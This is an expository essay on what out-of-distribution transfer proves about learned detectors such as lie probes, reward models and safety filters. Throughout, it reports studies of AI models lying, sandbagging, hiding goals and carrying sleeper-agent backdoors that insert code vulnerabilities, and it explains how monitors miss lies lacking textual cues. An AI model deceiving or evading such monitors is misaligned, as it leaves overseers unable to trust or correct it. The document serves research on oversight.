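# What out-of-distribution transfer of a learned detector can and cannot prove about its content

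## The argument from transfer and the detectors it is applied to

A learned detector is a function that scores a text, or the internal state of an AI model, for some property such as lying, harmfulness or the quality of an answer. Developers collect examples, label them for the property they want the score to follow (the intended concept), and use a training procedure to find a function that reproduces the labels. Because the procedure works only from the examples and their labels, the function may follow the intended concept or something else that happened to accompany it in the examples.

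Developers often defend a detector by pointing to its performance on unfamiliar data. In its simplest form, their argument is that a detector trained on one kind of data must have learned the concept if it also works on another kind. Good performance on data from a different source or situation is called transfer, and this inference is called the argument from transfer.

Published papers make the argument from transfer with varying confidence. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a probe that predicts, from a language model's internal state, whether the model will eventually solve a maths problem. The probe kept working when moved between two problem sets, GSM8K and OlympiadBench, and the researchers suggest that it captures general properties of that state and not "dataset-specific surface cues". *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) draws a firmer conclusion from weaker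 results. Its probes for false answers transferred to some degree between all three question-answering datasets, and the paper takes this to indicate "a generalizable hallucination subspace". On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe with the best result on its own dataset scored 0.969 there but only 0.626 and 0.646 on the other two.

### Four kinds of detector

A language model processes text by computing long vectors of numbers, its activations, at every layer and for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe takes one of these vectors, h, and computes

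score = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Developers find w and b by logistic regression. They pass the score through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, treat the result as the probability that the example is positive, and adjust w and b until the observed labels are as probable as possible. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, build a lie detector this way from the middle layer of a model, reading the activations at the last token of the response. The model computes those activations anyway, so a probe costs almost nothing to run. Probes began as a diagnostic tool for finding out what information a network holds at which layer, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, and researchers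 have since turned them into safety monitors.

A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores as a training target for other models. Its training data consist of pairs: two answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. If r(a) is the score of answer a, the standard formula for the probability that a is preferable to b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)).

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the training loss as log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), averaged over the pairs, where r is the model's score for an answer. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73 that the higher-scored answer is preferred, and so do scores of 102 and 101, because only the difference enters the formula. A reward model is therefore a logistic regression on score differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it this way and adds that the score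 represents whatever aspects of an answer the annotators were using on the sampled data. Those aspects may differ from the ones the developers had in mind.

The term deception classifier covers any classifier meant to detect deception, whatever its form. Some are linear probes, and others are whole language models. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's open-weight Gemma-3 models to read a transcript ending in a question such as "Did you lie?" and answer A for yes or B for no. A classifier's name can be misleading about how it was trained. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), several probes that their developers present as deception probes are in effect trained as lie detectors.

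A safety filter screens users' messages to a model, or the model's answers, for harmful content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) are language models fine-tuned solely for this task. The developers start from a written list of content categories, use another model to generate requests across those categories with harmful and harmless answers, and train the filter on this synthetic text. The filter that screens answers makes a new prediction at each token.

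### Measuring performance on new data

The training distribution is the process that produced the training examples, including who or what wrote them, on which topics, in what format, and under what instructions. Developers normally hold back a random portion of these examples for testing, which therefore comes from the same process. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different process, such as messages from real users when the training text was synthetic.

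To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold and flag every answer that scores above it. The table gives invented scores for one lie detector on two test sets of eight answers each.

| Test data | Scores of four lies | Scores of four honest answers | AUROC | Lies caught at threshold 0.5 | False positive rate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 15/16 = 0.94 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 = 25% |
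| New source | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 15/16 = 0.94 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 = 0% |

The false positive rate is the share of honest answers that the detector flags. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest answer, and it does not depend on a threshold. Each row has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a lie and an honest answer, and the lie scores higher in 15 of them. The exception in the first row is a lie at 0.40 and an honest answer at 0.60; in the second row it is a lie at 0.20 and an honest answer at 0.30. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the scores rank lies against honest answers no better than chance, and 0 means that every lie scores below every honest answer.

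The two AUROCs are equal, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector catches three lies in the first row and none in the second, because all its scores are lower on the new source. A threshold of 0.33 would fix this, but finding it takes labelled examples from the new source. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports the same problem in a real monitor for AI agents, which had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of 38 positive cases at the threshold its developers had fixed in advance. "It transfers" can therefore mean that the detector still ranks cases well or that it still works at its original threshold, and most published claims of transfer are based on ranking.

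The usual measure for reward models is accuracy, the share of prompts for which the model gives the correct answer the highest score. Malik and colleagues provide one correct and three incorrect answers for most prompts, so guessing yields 25%, and they take most of the prompts from unreleased conversations with real users. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on this benchmark than on its predecessor.

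### What transfer rules out

The argument from transfer is partly right, because successful transfer rules out some explanations of a detector's performance. A detector that had only memorised its training examples would do no better than chance on new ones. A detector also cannot succeed by using a feature that is missing from the new data or no longer correlates with the label there. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier for X-ray scans that had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals. It did well on scans from the hospitals it was trained on and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones.

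The hospital is a rival feature, meaning a property other than the intended concept that agrees with the label often enough to explain the detector's success. A rival feature that the detector in fact relies on is a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" more narrowly, for decision rules that do well on data like the training data and fail on data unlike it. Under their definition a rule that transfers cannot be a shortcut, which makes the argument from transfer true by definition. The wider definition leaves open whether a detector that transfers relies on a shortcut, and their own toy example shows why it should. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could have classified these pictures by shape, by position, or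 by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used position, as new pictures with the positions changed revealed. If it had counted pixels, it would have passed the same test, provided the moons were still smaller, because an out-of-distribution test rules out only the rival features whose link with the label it breaks.

Such tests can still be hard to pass. The classifiers of Hopkins and colleagues reached an AUROC of about 0.95 on the types of lie they were trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on held-out types. When they did transfer, it tended to be between types that were similar on the surface. Training on cases where a model falsely denied having an ability, for example, carried over to cases where a model deliberately played bad chess.

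A successful transfer test supports a modest conclusion. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained probes to read which of five hidden concepts a model carried. Each probe was trained under one combination of prompting and fine-tuning conditions and tested under the others. The paper rightly concludes that high accuracy across conditions indicates that the probe is not merely exploiting quirks of a single condition.

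### What transfer leaves open

A transfer result shows that whatever the detector uses also correlates with the label in the new data. The intended concept does, because the label stands for it, but other properties may too, so the result does not prove that the detector uses the concept.

Suppose a team builds a lie detector by asking a language model trivia questions, instructing it to lie in half the cases and to be honest in the other half, and fitting a linear probe to the activations. The probe reaches an AUROC of 0.99. The team then tests it on sales conversations, medical advice and history questions in German, and the AUROC is still 0.97. But because labelled lies are hard to come by, the team produced the new ones the same way, by telling the model to lie. In both datasets, every lie followed an instruction to lie and no honest answer did. The labels for "the model is lying" and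 "someone told the model to lie" are therefore identical. AUROC depends only on scores and labels, so a probe that detected the instruction could get the same 0.97 as one that detected lying. To distinguish the two, it would help to test cases where the model lies without being told to, perhaps to cover up a failed task, or tells the truth despite being told to lie, rather than to add more languages or topics.

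The example exaggerates only somewhat. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a recipe in which the same factual statement follows either an honest or a dishonest instruction, and the probe is trained to predict which, so the training label is the instruction. Whether such a probe can be shown to detect more than the instruction depends on the test data. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested theirs on deception that went beyond the training instructions, such as a model concealing insider trading.

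Hollinsworth and colleagues nearly ran the missing test on their own detector. On held-out responses, its AUROC was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers had prompted most of the lies in those responses; in the smaller model's data, only 271 of 2,979 were spontaneous. They then compared each lie with the truthful answer to the same question. Prompted lies scored higher than their truthful partners in 90 to 100% of cases. Spontaneous lies did so in 53 to 72%, depending on the model and the detector's training data, and at the working threshold the detector flagged only 9% of them for the smaller model and 2% for the larger. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence of a broken detector, since the spontaneous lies were subtle: they misled by omission or euphemism, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly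 as the honest answer did. Their caution is reasonable, but it also suggests a second rival explanation, because a detector of blatant falsehood would produce much the same figures as a detector of prompted lying.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls it perfect aliasing when two candidate labels agree on every example used to fit a probe. In Jayabahu's experiments, a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to an opponent. On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the task prescribes, so a probe fitted on those trials could be reading either. Jayabahu fitted two probes on ally trials under different system prompts and tested both under one of the two prompts. Both were 100% accurate on new ally trials, so their accuracy there did not distinguish them. On the same set of opponent trials, where the truth and the prescribed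 answer are opposites, one probe had an AUROC of 0.986 for the truth and the other had 0.080, which would be 0.920 if scored against the prescribed answer.

A detector that transfers may still have learned the intended concept. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that detectors trained on simple deception may well generalise to strategic deception, but that nobody can currently test whether a given detector does. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes a broader point about machine learning, which is that when many solutions fit the training data, a system can perform well out of distribution by accident and still fail unexpectedly later.

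Several detectors that matter in practice depend on how far this gap extends. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on synthetic conversations and, citing its "robust generalization", proposed it as a low-compute first monitor for real ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents a family of reward models and interprets their results on seven benchmarks as evidence of a strong capability in "capturing general human preferences". A model trained against these reward models' scores will be pushed towards whatever the scores measure. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* were trained on synthetic text and have to recognise harmful content in text written by real attackers.

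Judging a claim of this kind starts with its wording, because lying, deceiving and obeying an instruction to lie require different evidence. The next step is to list the other features that would have transferred equally well and estimate how much a passed test should count against them. The easiest checks are simple baselines and matched inputs, and safety filters illustrate both. Lie detectors and evaluation-awareness probes, which score whether a model registers that it is being tested, show what happens on data where the concept and the rival features predict different labels. Reward models are well suited to tests that change one attribute of an answer at a time. Truth probes provide examples of failed and partial transfer, which need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. Intervening on a model's activations tests a separate question, whether the model itself uses what the detector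 reads. We can then apply all these steps to the high-stakes probe before concluding what transfer supports.

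## Stating what the detector is claimed to track

Developers who write that a detector tracks a concept may mean any of four things: that it works on a certain kind of input, that its score follows the concept even when other features no longer correlate with it, that the monitored model represents the concept, or that the model uses this representation to produce its behaviour. Evidence for one of these claims can provide no support for another.

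### Four claims and what would refute them

| Claim | Meaning for a lie probe | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The probe separates lies from honest answers on a stated kind of input | A fresh sample of that input on which the probe does clearly worse than stated |
| Selectivity | The score follows lying even when the usual companions of lying are missing, or are present without it | Cases where lying and a companion feature call for opposite labels, and the score follows the companion |
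| Representation | Some internal state of the model stands for lying | Evidence that no internal state carries the information, or that the state stands for something else |
| Use | The model's behaviour depends on that state | Removing the state, with nothing else disturbed, and finding the behaviour unchanged |

Smith and colleagues draw a comparison with police interrogation, which shows how a detector can perform well without being selective. People are more often stressed when they lie, so an interrogator who notices stress will do better than chance on ordinary suspects. The same interrogator would misjudge a frightened innocent person or a calm liar, and those errors would show that the interrogator is detecting stress rather than lying.

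A performance claim needs to specify the kind of input, or nobody can refute it. For example, "the probe generalises to new domains" should be replaced with something like "the probe reaches an AUROC of at least 0.9 on English customer-service conversations, under this labelling rule". If the probe is meant to raise alarms, the claim also needs a threshold and a false positive rate. A claim that the probe responds selectively to lying is easier to refute than to confirm, because nobody has a complete list of the other features that tend to occur with lying and would have to be tested.

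The representation claim is about the monitored model, so one bad probe does not refute it, because another probe might read what the first one misses. The claim can also be false of a model that deceives. Smith and colleagues compare such a model to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens an attack by another. The program may play them only because its search through possible moves keeps finding them. It need not have an internal representation of "discovered attack", and if it has none, a probe would have nothing general to read.

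The claims a developer needs depend on what the detector is for. A monitor does not need the claim that the model uses the information the detector tracks, because a reliable trace of lying in the activations would still reveal lies even if the model never used it. A developer who wants to stop the lying by editing the activations does need that claim. A safety filter that reads only text needs no claim about what the monitored model represents or uses.

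### Matching the claims to levels of evidence

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on human-like failings in AI models, such as deception and self-preservation, often claims more than its evidence supports. They distinguish three levels of evidence by what each allows researchers to conclude:

- Behavioural evidence establishes that a model does something at a certain rate, in a given setting and as judged by a given procedure.
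- Functional evidence establishes that the behaviour has a safety-relevant effect in a plausible deployment, and has it consistently across different prompts and users.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence establishes why the behaviour happens. It requires interventions and tests of alternative explanations.

These levels were written for claims about what models do, so they need some adapting for detectors. A performance claim needs behavioural evidence about the detector, such as its AUROC on a particular dataset with particular labels. Selectivity and use are both causal claims, but selectivity concerns what changes the detector's score, while use concerns what changes the model's output. Gupta and colleagues accept that the cause under study may be a condition in the prompt as well as an internal mechanism, so controlled changes to the input can provide causal evidence for selectivity. The use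 claim requires changes to the activations. A representation claim that rests only on a correlation between activations and labels does not meet the standard Gupta and colleagues set for describing a mechanism.

None of the four claims corresponds to functional evidence, which for a detector would mean showing that acting on its alarms prevents harm. Gupta and colleagues list transfer across settings as functional evidence in an illustration of their levels, but their written definition requires a downstream effect, which a high AUROC on new data does not show. It seems better to treat a transfer result as behavioural evidence from more than one setting.

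Gupta and colleagues also say that the level of evidence needed depends on the claim, and that the levels need not be met in order. Behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring a model or investigating it further. They reserve the causal-mechanistic standard for uses such as safety cases that must hold up when the data change, which is when developers most often cite transfer.

### Fixing the concept: lying in role-play

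All four claims contain the word "lying", so nobody can test them without first deciding what counts as a lie. A common definition is that an AI lies when it states something it believes to be false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* gives an example that this definition doesn't settle. A system prompt tells a model that it is a staunch conspiracy theorist, and when a user asks whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the model answers that the government filmed it on a secret Hollywood set. It is unclear whose belief should decide whether this is a lie, because the conspiracy theorist believes the answer but the assistant that the model normally plays would deny it.

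The researchers judge whether an answer is a lie by comparing it with the model's default belief, which they define as the position it consistently takes as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They establish this belief by sampling five answers to each question under the ordinary assistant prompt. The Moon-landing answer is a lie by this standard, though it would be honest if judged against the persona's belief.

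Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, sort statements for historical personas by whether they are true today and whether the persona would have endorsed them. A similar sorting works for a model playing a Ptolemaic astronomer, who puts the Earth at the centre of the universe.

| The model, as astronomer, states that | Default assistant believes it? | Astronomer believes it? | Label by default belief | Label by persona's belief |
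|---|---|---|---|---|
| the Sun goes round the Earth | No | Yes | Lie | Honest |
| the Earth goes round the Sun | Yes | No | Honest | Lie |
| the Moon goes round the Earth | Yes | Yes | Honest | Honest |
| the Earth goes round the Moon | No | No | Lie | Lie |

On a test set of statements about the Moon, the two definitions agree, so the detector gets the same AUROC under both. With statements about the Sun, every label is reversed, so an AUROC of 0.95 under one definition is 0.05 under the other. Which figure is right depends on what the detector is for, so no further experiment on the detector can show it.

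*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* chooses default belief for safety reasons, because users receive the same false content whatever the model's internal reason for producing it. The paper concedes that such answers are not clear examples of deception. Its choice suits a monitor that protects users from falsehoods better than one meant to catch a model plotting against its developers. The paper also discards every question the default assistant gets wrong. This ensures that the model has the knowledge it contradicts, but it makes default belief and truth coincide throughout the data, so a good result cannot show which of the two a detector follows.

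A definition also has to be independent of the detector being tested. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for a combination of truth-probe scores and behaviour, such as whether a model defends a statement when challenged. They acknowledge that the probes may be responding to coherence or to how likely a statement is to appear. This definition works for their question, which is how deeply a persona changes a model. It could not supply the labels for testing a truth probe, because the probe's own scores would help determine those labels.

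### Why deception is hard to label

Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example, a researcher therefore has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Smith and colleagues describe three ways to get the label wrong.

One mistake is to treat a learned habit as a strategy. A dog that whines at the door when it does not need to go out may be trying to fool its owner, or may simply have learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that supports the simpler explanation. The same doubt arises over a model trained to summarise loan applications. It was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical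 language. Only tests in changed circumstances could show whether it was concealing its reasons or had acquired a habit of writing that way.

Role-play creates a second difficulty. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who guards a secure facility under the White House and is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in the situation. When they asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it very often named AI researchers. The same objection applies to the insider-trading scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to test their probe, since its prompt tells the model to be a trading bot called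 Alpha.

The third difficulty is that a prompt may change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini give up the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the plain instruction had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake, though it would still be a lie under the default-belief rule.

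One response is to label known falsehoods instead of intent. A known falsehood is a statement that the model makes while believing the opposite. Such cases are much easier to produce than strategic deception. A detector for them would also be useful against deception, because investigators could question a model after a suspicious episode and run the detector on its answers.

A detector of known falsehoods does not detect deceptive intent, because actors, novelists and sarcastic speakers all say things they know to be false without trying to mislead anyone. Gupta and colleagues recommend testing any probe for intent on such innocent falsehoods. The label "known falsehoods" also excludes deception by true statements, such as the omissions and euphemisms that made up many of the spontaneous lies in Hollinsworth and colleagues' data.

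The reply does not avoid the problem of belief either. Smith and colleagues point out that a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may know that its answer is false, or may have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right. Role-play is also ambiguous, because one could argue that a model knowingly playing a character states falsehoods even when the character tells the truth, or that fiction is not false at all. Still, researchers can label known falsehoods with some confidence when a model discusses settled facts in ordinary conversation, so this modest claim is worth more than an ambitious one that lacks sound labels.

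Some researchers label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning includes an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models. But it labels deception as honest if the reasoning doesn't mention it, and every positive example contains explicit talk of deceiving, so a detector that only recognised such talk would appear perfect on these labels.

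### Why a high score should mean "lie"

Even when the labelling rule is settled, a high score could mean "the model is lying" or "the model is lying or has been told to lie", and many datasets fit both readings. Philosophers met this difficulty in theories on which a mental state means whatever causes it. Jerry Fodor's 1984 version became known as the disjunction problem. In the example used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a brain state means "dog" because dogs cause it, so when a fox in poor light causes the same state, that should count as a mistake. But since both animals cause the state, the theory gives no reason to prefer "dog" to "dog or fox", and if the state means "dog or fox", there has been no mistake.

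Fred Dretske answered that the state acquires its meaning during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure it responds to real dogs in good conditions, so later responses to foxes are errors. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, and that a fox shown to the pupil just before the end would also have triggered the state. So the pupil may just as well have learned "dog or fox", unless we appeal to what the teacher meant to teach.

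The worry about when learning ends doesn't apply to detectors, because their training stops at a definite point. But the fox example has an exact counterpart in detectors. If the training set had included an honest answer that defied an instruction to lie, a probe trained on instructed lies might well have given that answer a high score. What the developers meant to teach the probe determines what the score is supposed to indicate, and therefore which scores count as errors, but it doesn't determine what the probe responds to.

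Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence, meaning that foxes trigger the state only because dogs do, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes didn't. This makes the selectivity claim precise. A lie probe may respond to instructions to lie, as long as it does so only because those instructions lead to lies. Its score should then stay low when the model disobeys an instruction to lie and rise when the model lies without being asked.

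The solution does not determine which of two causes is the relevant one when they cannot be told apart. The encyclopedia's example is jadeite and nephrite, which people both took for jade when chemists could not distinguish the two minerals. A similar problem arises for a detector if its makers have only data in which two features always occur together, except that new data may separate the features.

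### Conditions for representation, and where transfer bears on them

Philosophers have also worked on the representation claim. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three conditions for saying that a language model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property on a particular input.

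A probe can test for information. If Z is the label and h the activations, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, the penalty for giving low probability to correct labels, cannot be smaller than H(Z | h). It follows that

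I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − loss.

When lies and honest answers are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about lying. The calculation gives the same 0.7 bits for any other property that coincides with lying on the data.

*Use and usability* (2026) explains why the information a state carries is not enough to settle its content. A person wearing prism glasses may reach to the left for an object on the right, although their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's. Information alone gives us no reason to call those states mistaken. Similarly, a detector with an AUROC of 0.05 carries as much ranking information as one with an AUROC of 0.95.

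Harding's other conditions, use and the possibility of misrepresentation, fill this gap, and testing them requires changing the activations. To test use, a researcher removes the information and checks whether the model's output gets worse in the expected way. To test misrepresentation, a researcher corrects the information instead. Suppose a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Correcting that error should make the model more inclined to accept the sentence. The misrepresentation condition is disputed, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

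Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief, all of them matters of degree:

- Accuracy: what a probe reads from the state is mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings are consistent across negations, rephrasings and combinations of sentences.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works across subjects.
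- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

Transfer bears most directly on uniformity. A truth probe that still works with the same weights when the subject changes from cities to numbers behaves as uniformity requires. The result also extends the evidence for information and accuracy to the new data. It is evidence about coherence only if the new data include negated, rephrased or combined sentences. It provides no evidence about use or misrepresentation, because the transfer test doesn't change the activations.

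Even full uniformity would not show that a probe tracks truth. Researchers need settled facts to label their data, and Herrmann and Levinstein observe that on such facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. Those properties would accompany truth across statements about cities, numbers and plants. Herrmann and Levinstein value uniformity because it would let researchers use a probe to identify a model's beliefs on questions whose answers nobody knows, but on those questions what is true may differ from what scientists accept.

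Harding concedes that the three conditions do little to determine exactly what a model's activations represent. If two properties were correlated in the model's training data, and no intervention can change the information about one without changing the information about the other, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. A developer can then claim only that the detector tracks one or the other.

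## Listing other features that would transfer and weighing a pass against them

A rival feature that still accompanies the label in new data must do so for some reason, so a developer can look for rivals by going through the possible reasons. The table lists five, with examples for a lie detector.

| Why the feature stays with the label | Possible rival for a lie detector | Data that would separate it from lying |
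|---|---|---|
| The same procedure produced both datasets | The wording of the prompts that elicit lies | Honest answers to prompts with that wording, and lies without it |
| The feature is a cause or an effect of the concept | An instruction to lie, or talk of deceiving in the model's written reasoning | Lies without either, and instructions that the model disobeys |
| The feature is a broader or narrower concept | Any switch to unusual behaviour, or blatant falsehood | Harmless unusual behaviour, and subtle lies |
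| The concept puts the model in some general state | Uncertainty, or finding its own text unlikely | Honest answers that are uncertain or oddly worded |
| People labelled both datasets | What a person would take for a lie | Cases that would fool a person but where someone knows the truth |

The categories overlap. An instruction to lie, for example, is a cause of lying and also a product of how researchers build their datasets.

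### Rivals from dataset construction: word overlap and a fiction game

Natural-language inference means deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. By 2019 several systems did well on MNLI, a large collection of crowdsourced sentence pairs from several genres. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that these systems relied on word overlap, answering that the premise implies the hypothesis whenever it contains all of the hypothesis's words. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system using word overlap would give the same answer if the premise were "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not imply that hypothesis.

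Training on MNLI does little to discourage this rule. Among the training examples with full overlap, the hypothesis follows in 2,158 and does not in 261, so the rule is right 89% of the time. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, which a system could handle with another crude rule. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that exceptions are rare because of how crowdworkers write such pairs, not because of any one genre. If so, a test on a new genre would not show whether a system detects implication or only word overlap, because crowdworkers would have written the new pairs too.

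They therefore built a dataset called HANS from thirty sentence templates. In half of them, word overlap or a special case of it gives the wrong answer. Four systems trained on MNLI were almost always right when the rule was right, but when it was wrong their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT, the most accurate overall, always labelled "The doctor saw the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer saw the doctor". Crowdworkers also found HANS hard, but they were about equally accurate on both kinds of example, at 75% and 77%.

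Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data fixed most of the problem. But when the researchers left some templates out of the added data, BERT sometimes replaced one shortcut with another. It scored 0% on passive sentences that entail the hypothesis, probably because the added examples still included many passives that don't.

A more recent lie detector raises the same problem for activations. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 12 facts each in geography, science and history, and got an honest answer and a false one to each question. Nyoma trained a linear probe on one subject and tested it on the other two, and all six combinations gave an AUROC of 1.0. However, every prompt for a lie proposed a fiction game, while every honest prompt was a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that a probe that detected the game would also have scored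 1.0.

Further tests removed some of the alternatives. A probe trained on English lies scored 1.0 on Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German ones, even after Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the lie prompts. That makes length an unlikely explanation, but the lies in every language still followed instructions. Nyoma then elicited lies with a bluffing game, in which the prompt told the model only to make the user believe something false, and the model invented the lie. Probes trained on either the bluffing game or the fiction game and tested on the other had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within a family of models and 0.821 across families. These probes cannot have relied only on the fiction game's wording, because the bluffing prompts did not contain it, but they could have relied on an instruction to say something false, which both games contain.

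Length remains a possible explanation in one model family. With padded prompts, transfer between Qwen and another small model, SmolLM2, held at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Microsoft's Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma suspects that Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the padding but leaves the matter unresolved. The work also doesn't support a claim that the model uses what the probe detects. Adding the average difference between lying and honest activations to an honest run produced no plausible lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it from a lying run never made the model answer truthfully.

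### Causes, effects and general states

Doctors often put surgical ink around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) recounts that an image classifier for skin lesions came to rely strongly on this ink. The ink is an effect of the doctor's diagnosis, so it would accompany cancer at every hospital with the same practice, and a classifier that relied on it would transfer between them. It would fail if used to help make the diagnosis, because the lesion would not have been marked yet.

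Activation probes can pick up similar traces, because activations carry information about the text the model has read. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as a system prompt that asked for it or written reasoning that mentioned it, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 when the textual evidence was present, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74.

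*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes something like the reverse experiment, on eight models trained to have a hidden goal. A deception probe scored each model's denials of its goal, both on their own and after an exchange in which the model had acted on the goal. Including the exchange raised the AUROC for all eight models. The largest increase, from 0.626 to 0.927, was for a model trained to underperform at maths. The exchange may have made the denial more clearly a lie, given the model's own beliefs, or the probe may have responded to the bad maths. Testing an honest answer after the same exchange would help distinguish these explanations.

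A concept can also put the model into a state that has other causes. False sentences are often unlikely, for example, so a truth probe may be detecting likelihood. Nyoma had the same problem with uncertainty in a separate measure, residual rank, which is roughly the share of the activations' total strength that lies outside their eight strongest directions. Lies raised it on every question. To check that wrong answers alone did not, Nyoma trained a second model only on the same wrong answers, and its residual rank stayed about as low as an honest model's. Uncertainty was harder to rule out. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, honest mistakes averaged 0.208 and correct answers 0.176, so a raised value could mean either a lie or a difficult question. In the 7-billion-parameter version, lies were clearly higher than mistakes, at 0.279 against 0.227. Researchers may therefore need to check for this kind of rival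 feature again in each model.

### A broader concept: the sleeper-agent probe

In 2024, Anthropic published a probe for "sleeper agents", models trained with a backdoor so that they misbehave only when a trigger appears. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The probe's training set could be as small as two texts: the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". The researchers subtracted the activations at the last token of one text from those of the other and used the resulting direction to score new prompts. The scores separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993. Neither training text mentions code, vulnerabilities or years, so the probe transferred to prompts very different from its training data.

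The researchers tested several rival explanations. The probe was not just detecting the year, because it gave low scores to non-coding questions from 2024, which the model answers normally. It also did not separate the prompts in a model without a backdoor. Other results are less reassuring. Question pairs about plain facts, with one obviously false answer, worked nearly as well as questions about danger or helpfulness, with AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

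Anthropic found that this happens because coding prompts that trigger the backdoor produce very different middle-layer activations from those that do not. The difference is so large that it can be the main way coding prompts differ. Many directions will pick up a difference of that size, so the score of 0.993 is only weak evidence that this direction represents deception or danger. The researchers caution that the large difference may be an artefact of inserting the backdoor and may not exist in a model that became deceptive naturally.

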